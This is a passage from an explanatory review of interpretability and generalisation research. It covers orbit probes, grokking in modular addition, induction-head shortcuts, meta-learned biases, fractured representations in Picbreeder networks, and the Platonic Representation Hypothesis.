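Full fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Afterwards, speed and distance from the sun were harder to read from the activations, but mass was not. Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the failure in our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues say their larger force test included stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

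Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict simulated supernova explosions, but the networks did this badly. A linear probe for the energy was wrong by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, so the network had apparently learned about energy during the fine-tuning used to test it.

The linear probe had weaknesses too. Its correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimate of the force's size was off by about 70 per cent for Uranus. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced a formula with a 1/r² term, but also an extra term that isn't in Newton's law.

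A correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it seems that the network represents Newton's law of gravity. It corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 for the force in networks that mainly represented ellipses. The experiments differ in other ways, but a network that predicts orbits by continuing ellipses could well produce the result that Internò and colleagues report.

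Vafa and colleagues had anticipated the disagreement, pointing out that a probe may find information that the network doesn't use when it learns something new. An engineer who plans to fine-tune the network needs to know whether it will use that information, so a failure under fine-tuning matters in practice even if the network encoded the force beforehand.

### Training on many force laws

These explanations lead to different predictions about the result of training an ordinary long-context transformer on orbits under many different force laws.

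| Explanation of the original failure | Prediction for training on many laws |
|---|---|
| The architecture lacked the right bias | The network still fits curves, and represents forces accurately only if smoothness and locality are added |
| The task was too narrow | The network moves towards representing forces, because one kind of curve no longer fits all the data |
| Fine-tuning is too harsh | A linear probe finds the force, as it did after training on one law, but narrow fine-tuning still destroys it |

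Liu's blog post recommends more varied tasks and an architecture with some local attention. Variety should help because ellipses are unusual. Among attractive forces that depend only on distance, only inverse-square and spring-like forces make every bounded orbit a closed curve. Under most others, the planet traces a rosette that never exactly repeats. With three bodies of similar mass, the motion can be chaotic, and there may be no simple curve for a model to continue.

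A few extra laws might not be enough, because the network could learn a separate kind of curve for each. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that in much simpler problems, such as fitting straight-line relationships, transformers memorised their training tasks when there were few and switched to a general method as the variety of tasks increased.

No published study of orbits seems to have tried this. The closest experiment used robot arms. In *FoLaSim*, Gu and Yan (2026) built a simulator that can change how a machine responds to force, for instance by making its parts denser, without changing how it looks. They trained a small network on arms that looked the same but followed different laws. Given a record of how an arm had moved, the network inferred that arm's law and predicted its response with an average error below 0.06 degrees. When trained on only one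 law, the network did not use the record.

This supports the explanation that the orbit task was too narrow, because varying the law changed what the network learned to use. But the arms' laws differed mainly in quantities such as mass and friction and kept the same general form. A network could learn to estimate those quantities without being able to discover an unfamiliar force law. Gu and Yan also tested four large video models, which failed to adjust when the law changed and relied more on examples of machines that looked similar.

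Other work on varied physical data leaves the question open. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) describes a network that predicted some kinds of flow absent from its training data, including supersonic flows, better than competing models did. But the test measured only predictive accuracy, which can't distinguish Kepler's solution from Newton's. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that world models trained with current objectives don't recover the process that generated the data.

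## Arithmetic and other small tasks with known solutions

Probes of the orbit networks gave conflicting results about what the networks had learned. Some tasks are small enough that researchers can work out a network's whole algorithm from its weights, which avoids this problem. They can then check Gwern's argument that a general method should eventually beat memorising.

### From memorising to generalising

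In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

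Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network had learned a trigonometric algorithm:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. Combine the two points, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.
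4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take 10 + 3 on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). Step 2 gives (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87. At a second frequency, where each hour counts as 150 degrees, the correct answer also scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives the correct answer a total of 2, while the highest wrong total is 1. The network, which worked modulo 113, used five frequencies, where a single one would have given the correct answer a lead of only about 0.0015.

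In a test of this account, removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

They also measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric algorithm gradually formed, although the loss on new pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded and accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, and by pass 14,000 the network had generalised.

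The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the trigonometric one uses smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats training on this task as a competition between a memorising solution and a generalising one.

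This supports Gwern's argument that a general method can displace memorised answers, but the bias towards simplicity came partly from a penalty the engineers chose. The network was also trained on almost a third of all possible problems, far more than the share of all possible texts that any language model could be trained on.

### One algorithm or several

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks seemed to add in a different way. They call the algorithm described above the "Clock". It has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The other algorithm, which they call the "Pizza", takes the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle.

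On a clock face, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is on the opposite side of the centre from the midpoint of 4 and 9. For pairs that add up to 2, the line is turned by 15 degrees. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line, which requires only absolute values and no multiplication.

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

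They then varied a setting that blends ordinary attention with a fixed version that treats all inputs equally. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with less tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on new pairs, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

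Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo P arranged the numbers in clean circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a consistent finding across studies. It contrasts the circle with neural collapse, a theory of classifiers that predicts a representation with P − 1 dimensions for this task. The circle has only two dimensions and preserves the order of the numbers.

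In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

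A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't help directly. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, and a neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together in that order. Many wrong answers fall into the same group as the right one at one frequency, but few do so at every frequency.

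They prove that a network can clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, for both prime and composite moduli. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with simple combinations of waves, many networks with up to four layers kept perfect accuracy. However, networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding a layer or learned vectors reduced this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

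Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. At the most general level, all correct networks do the same thing, because they all add. The description by McCracken and colleagues is more informative because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but it still allows different calculations.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, concluding that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. For a single frequency, these inputs formed the same disc of midpoints in both networks. The dispute is about the intermediate steps, since a network that starts from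 midpoints can still produce the scores that Nanda and colleagues found.

The shape of the representation still depended on the architecture. A plain network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, rather than their sum, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions.

None of these representations is optimal in the strict sense. For addition modulo 59, a minimal representation would keep only the sum, which takes 5.9 bits if all pairs are equally likely. The disc also encodes which two numbers produced the sum, but not their order, for a total of 10.8 bits. The torus encodes the order too, for a total of 11.8 bits. Later layers may discard the excess, but the networks reached perfect accuracy without earlier layers discarding it.

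### How varied the data must be

Weight decay can't favour a general method if a shortcut is just as easy to learn. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied how the variety of the training data determines whether a transformer learns the shortcut or the general method.

Each sequence in their task contains some irrelevant tokens, a trigger, an answer, the same number of irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. The model then has to repeat the answer. With three irrelevant tokens in each stretch, the first trigger is in position 4, the answer in position 5 and the second trigger in position 9.

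A general solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. Researchers call a part of a transformer that does this an induction head. A shortcut is to copy the token halfway back, at position (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Both are always right on the training data, but the shortcut fails when the two stretches have different lengths.

Kawata and colleagues measure variety with what they call the max-sum ratio:

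R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of irrelevant tokens in each stretch, and q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with that number. The maximum and the sum both run over all lengths in the training data. If every sequence has the same length, R is 1. R is 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 if lengths from 10 to 15 are. More variety in length lowers R, and so do longer sequences.

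They prove that the threshold is on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of different triggers. The transformer learns to copy correctly below a lower limit of this order, whatever the lengths of the two stretches, and fails on some sequences above a higher limit of the same order.

The ratio compares the strength of two training signals. The transformer learns a different link between positions from each length, so more varied lengths spread out the shortcut's signal. The signal for the general method is the same at every length, but it is divided among the triggers, so more triggers require more varied data.

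The proof covers both finite samples and unlimited training data, so above the upper limit, adding more sequences with the same mixture of lengths would not help. This is the clearest result so far on why advocates of scale ask for varied data as well as more data.

However, the proof is for a one-layer transformer that receives each token together with the previous one, and each of its two weight matrices is trained for only one step. An ordinary three-layer transformer also copied better as lengths became more varied, but the transition was less sharp.

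*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) connects this result to how children learn words. Children learn that balls are round, and also that shape usually determines what an object is called. Cacioli trained transformers with 3.4 million to 25.6 million parameters on invented nouns, each paired with a fixed shape. The transformers always chose the right shape for familiar nouns but scored 50 to 52 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. Increasing the amount of similar text made no difference. But the test seems to give the model no example of the new object's shape, and without one no learner could do better than chance. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the transformers had not learned the general rule.

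### Training on many related tasks

Practice on many tasks can give a network an inductive bias that its architecture lacks. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how far such practice removes the differences between plain networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. They trained 430 networks by meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights and the size of its training steps so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. Their networks took one training step on each new task.

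In the first experiment, the networks had to learn a rule such as "red and striped" from ten labelled pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. In the second, they had to distinguish between 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, given five examples of each. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The networks with random starting weights took 200 training steps on each new task.

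| Network | Rules, random start | Rules, meta-learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, meta-learned start | Characters, meta-learned from ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.5 | 93.5 | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 84.2 | 93.7 | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 81.8 | 94.6 | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 80.7 | 94.3 | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

On the rule tasks, meta-learning reduced the gap between the best and worst architectures from 6.7 points to 1.1. On the character tasks, it reduced the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM remained far behind. The convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images mattered most when the practice tasks were least like the test. Its lead grew to 34 points when those tasks came only from ancient alphabets.

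The third experiment used modular arithmetic. A network received noisy examples of numbers' remainders after division by some modulus, and had to predict the remainders of numbers from 0 to 99. After training on odd moduli up to 39, the networks did fairly well on even moduli. With 100 examples shown as pictures, their average squared errors were between 1.0 and 1.4.

After meta-training on moduli from 1 to 20, all four architectures failed on moduli from 21 to 40. Their errors were between 54 and 92, although the 100 examples covered every number they had to predict. Always guessing the average remainder would give an error of about 80. Networks with random starting weights did better after a single step, with errors between 43 and 51, so the meta-learned bias was harmful here. In one example, an LSTM produced curves like those for the moduli it was trained on, despite clear evidence for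 a different modulus.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains a network only weakly compared with its starting weights, except when the network has to generalise far beyond its practice tasks. This is good evidence that different architectures can acquire similar biases. But the researchers measured only errors, so the networks may still represent the tasks differently. The networks were also small, with at most 64 units per hidden layer in the plain networks, LSTMs and transformers.

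### Transformers tuned to one task

A general architecture may work on many tasks without being the best design for any of them. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by changing a transformer's non-linear functions, without which it would be little more than a linear model. These include the GeLU, which acts on each neuron's input, and the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions.

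They replaced these functions with adjustable curves made of straight pieces. They first trained several transformers together on a task. The transformers had different weights but shared the curves, which the researchers adjusted using separate examples. They then fixed the curves and trained a new transformer from scratch, so any improvement had to come from the curves rather than from weights learned earlier.

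Tuning produced large gains on small algorithmic tasks. The tuned transformers learned ordinary addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than standard ones. On some tasks, standard transformers did well or badly depending on their random starting weights, and tuning removed most of this variation. Tuning also helped transformers copy sequences longer than those in their training data, though not perfectly. For this task, the researchers tuned the curves on sequences of up to 15 tokens but trained the weights only on sequences of up to 10, so some of the improvement came from the longer examples.

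Teney and colleagues then trained each tuned design on the other tasks. The table shows some of the results. Each number is the difference in accuracy from a standard transformer, in percentage points, after a fixed number of training steps. In the lookup task, the model must find a marker in a list and give the item after it.

| Design tuned for | Memorising | Modular addition | Nested arithmetic | Lookup | Copying |
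|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | +43 | 0 | −4 | −10 | −15 |
| Modular addition | +16 | +16 | −1 | −9 | +6 |
| Addition with reversed digits | +14 | +6 | +29 | +6 | +12 |
| Copying | 0 | +3 | −11 | +11 | +19 |

The design tuned for memorising arbitrary pairs was worse than the standard one at lookup and copying, which require a general method. Teney and colleagues conclude that the designs are very task-specific and that improving performance on one task makes a design less universal.

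But in the full results, designs used on a task other than their own beat the standard transformer in 37 of 56 combinations and did worse in 13. The design tuned for addition with reversed digits was better on all eight tasks. This suggests that the standard transformer is a poor choice for this whole group of tasks, and that one general design could improve on it. The researchers measured accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, so some of these gains may come only from faster learning and disappear with longer training.

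The gains were much smaller on real text and code. On simple children's stories, tuning raised next-token accuracy from 63.7 to 64.4 per cent. Almost all of the benefit came from replacing the GeLU. Replacing the softmax usually made little difference or made results worse.

Designs tuned on one kind of text usually worked on others. A design tuned to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time improved predictions on all seven datasets of text and code. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by 12 per cent on Python code, twice the improvement from the design tuned on Python itself. But the design tuned for nested arithmetic raised perplexity on every dataset, by between 13 and 358 per cent.

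The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language but not for arithmetic. Language models have to handle both tasks, but Teney and colleagues haven't yet tuned one design on both together. Their models were tiny compared with current language models, and they acknowledge that the differences between designs may vanish with more data.

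## One picture produced by two differently trained networks

Networks that learned modular addition reached perfect accuracy in more than one way, but researchers could describe many of the solutions with short formulas. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a network that gives almost exactly the right outputs but whose internals look disorganised. They call the belief that better performance must mean better internal representations "representational optimism", and they challenge it by comparing pairs of networks that draw the same picture.

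### A network that draws one picture

Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour:

(x, y, d, 1) → (hue, saturation, brightness)

The coordinates x and y run from −1 to 1, and d is proportional to the distance from the centre. Running the network once for every pixel draws the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compare the picture to everything a chatbot could ever say.

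The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each the output of a small network, and picked one or more as parents. The program changed the parents' weights at random, occasionally added a neuron or a connection, and displayed the offspring. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. Nobody set a target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could start selecting for teapots. Kumar and colleagues chose three of the results: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

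They then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw each picture. Evolution had given the original networks irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with the skull's wiring, so the researchers rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. They gave this layered design new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the evolved picture. The trained network drew an almost identical picture.

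This is an unusually direct test of whether a network captures what generated its data, because the evolved network generated that data. The trained network also had the layers and neuron types needed to reproduce the evolved solution exactly.

### Neuron maps and weight sweeps

A neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, or map, that shows everything the neuron does. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons correspond to the skull's outline, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 of the maps are new, and the rest repeat maps from earlier layers. In the trained skull network, most maps are lopsided patchworks with fine ripples, and the two halves match only at the output, after 12 layers. The trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately.

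In a second test, called a weight sweep, the researchers gradually changed one weight and redrew the picture. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network opens the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. A weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, sweeps usually distort the whole picture and break its symmetry. Some weights change the size of the trained apple, but they also change the stem.

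Kumar and colleagues say the evolved network has a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network encodes a regularity such as symmetry once and reuses it, and factored because separate features can vary independently. They say the other network has a fractured entangled representation, meaning that it encodes the same regularity several times in unrelated ways (fractured) and mixes features that should be independent (entangled). Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce this second kind, possibly in large models too.

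Kumar and colleagues measured the training loss and counted the new maps, but they judged the symmetry of the maps and the meaning of the sweeps by eye. They selected representative sweeps that showed both networks at their best, and published the full set. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, they count a wink as an orderly change, although it also breaks the skull's symmetry.

### Why the difference might matter

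Suppose a picture gets brighter with distance from a vertical centre line, so that its brightness is |x|. One network could compute

brightness = w · |x|

with w = 1. Another could use a separate neuron for each side:

brightness = u · max(x, 0) + v · max(−x, 0)

with u = v = 1. The outputs are the same at every pixel, so no test of outputs can tell the networks apart. But if w rises to 1.5, both sides brighten together. If u rises to 1.5, the brightness at x = 0.5 becomes 0.75, while at x = −0.5 it stays at 0.5. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem: two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree when someone intervenes.

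Kumar and colleagues expect three kinds of harm from fractured representations:

- **Generalisation.** If new examples show that the right side should be brighter, the first network will also correct the left side, but the second won't.
- **Creativity.** Small changes to a unified skull network produce other plausible skulls, while changes to a fractured one mostly produce damage.
- **Continual learning.** Each update to a fractured network can undo regularities that it only appeared to have learned.

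These arguments assume that later tasks share the regularities of the first. If the next picture is brighter on one side, the second network can draw it by changing one weight, but the first can't draw it at all. Both representations are sufficient for drawing this skull, which doesn't require the mouth to move separately. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed description of one skull might not allow for winking or opening the jaw. A factored representation is therefore better only when the tasks extend beyond the one the network was trained on.

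Their evidence that fracturing would cause these harms comes mainly from the sweeps. A more direct test would be to train both networks on a second picture, then compare how quickly they learn it and how much of the first they forget.

### Rotated features and other controls

The trained network might be well organised in a way that single neurons don't reveal. For example, a direction that combines many neurons could control the mouth. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the maps along the directions in which each layer's activations vary most. The trained network's maps looked slightly more orderly but still nothing like the evolved network's.

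They also changed a whole column of weights in a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation of the layer's features. The evolved network still produced orderly changes, while the trained one still produced distortions. The trained network could still have order along one special set of directions, which a random rotation would probably miss. But the evolved network is a useful control because the same test did reveal its order.

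The unusual mixture of neurons, which included sine waves and bell curves, might also have caused the disorganised maps. The researchers repeated the training with standard networks whose neurons only set negative inputs to zero. The maps were still disorganised, with fine ripples that cancelled out by the final layer.

However, the paper lists no weight decay among its training settings. Weight decay was decisive in modular addition, so the experiment may underestimate what gradient descent can do with it.

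### Evolution, human choice and wiring

The two networks differ in much more than the algorithm that set their weights. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, before any face did, and later changes built on it. The evolved network also started small and grew, while the trained one was full size from the start.

Human selection may matter even more. Picbreeder's visitors chose among images produced by random changes to a network's weights. Networks whose images varied in orderly ways when their weights changed were more likely to have attractive offspring, and so to be chosen again. Weight sweeps test for much the same property, so evolution on Picbreeder favoured networks that do well on them, while nothing in gradient descent did.

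In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a target mattered more than the evolutionary algorithm, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one. A writer on the Emerging Scholars Blog (2025) doubts that evolution generally produces factored representations, since many biological traits depend on many genes.

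In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures instead of people. They then varied the weights of a network that had evolved to draw a skull. Even varying the most influential weights changed the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But no weight clearly controlled a feature such as the mouth. Human choice may therefore be unnecessary for a robust picture but still help to separate its features. This evidence comes from only one skull, which is cruder than the original. Earle and colleagues acknowledge that its network also differs from the trained one in how its wiring developed.

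In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues tested the role of wiring. When they kept an evolved network's sparse connections and retrained the other weights with gradient descent, some of the maps became symmetric. They also started with a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons whose maps nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its maps more orderly. Other ways of pruning to the same size didn't make the maps more orderly. The best number of layers differed between pictures.

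Do and colleagues replaced some of the judgement by eye with a score. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull:

score = (weights for which the answer is yes) / (all non-zero weights)

Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures. Removing similar neurons scored 5 to 7 per cent with the weakest optimiser and 18 to 28 per cent with a better one. But the score measures robustness more than factoring, because a weight that opens the mouth and a weight that does nothing would both pass.

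They also argue mathematically that well-organised solutions make up a shrinking share of all solutions as a network gets wider, so scale alone should tend to produce fractured ones. Huh and colleagues propose instead that larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions. A solution's share of all solutions doesn't determine how often training finds it. Do and colleagues also tested only plain networks drawing pictures.

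### Encouraging regular representations

Two of the original researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, later helped develop a way to make gradient descent produce more regular maps. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, first repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular maps after ordinary training. They then added a penalty:

loss = error in the picture + λ · error in reconstructing the maps

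A second network compresses each neuron's map into two numbers and tries to reconstruct it. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which favours regular maps because they are easier to reconstruct. With the penalty, the butterfly network's maps became more symmetric in successful runs, so gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracturing. However, the result depended on the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body became slightly less accurate.

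Since the penalty rewards regular maps, the maps alone don't show that regularity is useful. Sheppard and colleagues ran a more informative test on division modulo 97. They trained small transformers on half of the problems and recorded how many steps the models took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other half. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps. Adding a version of the penalty that acts on attention reduced it to 8,000.

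Without weight decay, the same penalty reduced the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never reached 99 per cent. These figures count only the transformer's training steps, not the computation the second network required. Still, they provide better evidence than the pictures do that regular representations can help a network generalise, at least when the task has a simple rule.

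### From one picture to large models

Reproducing a single picture is a very narrow task. The researchers judged the output only on pixels in the training set, so memorising them would not make the output worse. Gwern's argument for general solutions depends on a growing variety of examples, which this experiment lacked.

Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions. They think the network might at some point learn that all skulls are symmetric, or it might accumulate more fractured solutions. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, its orderly structure disappeared, but three pictures offer far less variety than advocates of scale have in mind.

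For evidence from large models, Kumar and colleagues looked for skills that work in one context and fail in a similar one.

| Model | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adding up pencils, pens and erasers | Adding up chickens, ducks and geese |
| GPT-4o, text | Replacing chosen numbers in a list | Replacing chosen words in a sentence |
| GPT-4o, images | Drawing a man's hand with an extra thumb | Drawing an ape's hand with an extra thumb |

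GPT-3 correctly counted nine office supplies in all three trials but answered ten for the same numbers of animals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for the two sums.

The examples have other possible explanations. Replacing words, unlike replacing numbers, can conflict with grammar, and pictures of apes' hands are probably rarer than pictures of human hands. The text comparisons also repeat a single prompt for each condition, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the failures are.

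GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues say it may have unified its methods of counting or just learned more cases. But if failures count as evidence of fracturing and successes don't count against it, behavioural tests alone can't refute the hypothesis.

Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on an Othello network that used rules tied to particular squares, such as one that applied only if A4 had just been played and B4 and C4 were occupied. Another study found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for approximate sums. Some researchers suspect that the orbit networks rely on special cases in a similar way.

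Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence from large models as mixed. Researchers have found orderly, low-dimensional patterns in language models' activations for counting, colours and days of the week. But GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3 per cent when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in a fractured way.

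If so, the problem would be worst at the frontier of knowledge, where data are scarce, as Kumar and colleagues fear. Recent AI proofs of open mathematical problems count against the strongest version of this worry, although better representations might have made those proofs possible with less data or search. Testing this possibility would require a measure of fracturing that works inside large models, and Sheppard and colleagues say better measures are still needed.

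## Similarity between vision models and language models

The two networks that drew the same skull had very different internals, but Huh and colleagues expect large, broadly trained models to have similar ones. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained with different objectives on different data, even pictures and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects.

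### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and their numbers have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each model places close together. For every item, they find the k items with the most similar vectors in each model and calculate

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Here A is the set of nearest neighbours in the first model, B is the set in the second, and |A ∩ B| is the number of items in both. The models' score is the average over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give the vision model photographs and the language model their captions.

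Suppose k is 2 and there are five captioned photographs, showing a husky, a wolf, a fox, a poodle and a cat. The husky's nearest neighbours are the wolf and the fox in the vision model, and the wolf and the poodle in the language model. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the husky's overlap is 0.5. If the other four photographs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average over all five is also 0.5.

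That score is no evidence of similarity, because two models with randomly assigned neighbours would get the same score on average. For k neighbours among n items, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), which is 2/4 here. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, it is only about 0.01.

### The original scores

Huh and colleagues first compared the representations of 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and the 10 nearest neighbours of each photograph. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model's score was at least 80 per cent of the best model's. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

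However, 49 of the 78 models had the same small ResNet design and type of training loss, and differed only in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Comparing these 49 can show the effect of the data, but not of size or architecture. Networks trained on realistic photographs may solve more tasks, and they may resemble one another simply because their training data are alike.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models of 560 million to 65 billion parameters, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. Language models that were better at predicting web text had representations more similar to those of vision models, and larger vision models also tended to score higher.

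The scores were still far below 1. DINOv2, a vision model trained on photographs without text, scored at most about 0.16 in the main comparison, which means that it and the language model shared an average of about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between the scores and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" accepts that models can't fully converge if their data contain different information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. The paper suggests that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how similar the models can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the similarity between language and vision models.

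Huh and colleagues also caution that models could become alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world, since researchers often try to make models that think like people and favour designs that run well on existing chips. They add that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, because a shortcut may serve them better. They had not yet seen the same degree of convergence in robotics.

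### Correcting for width and depth

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items. For each model, a researcher makes a table of the inner products between all pairs of vectors, then adjusts it so that every row and column averages zero. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, K and L:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with this measure. They preferred neighbour overlap because it doesn't depend on the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

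Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher scores by chance. One cause is width, the number of values in each vector. A vector usually has a large inner product with itself. In a wide model, its inner products with other items' vectors can be small by comparison, so the tables of two unrelated models resemble each other along the diagonal. For unrelated random vectors of d numbers each, the expected CKA over n items is roughly

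d / (d + n)

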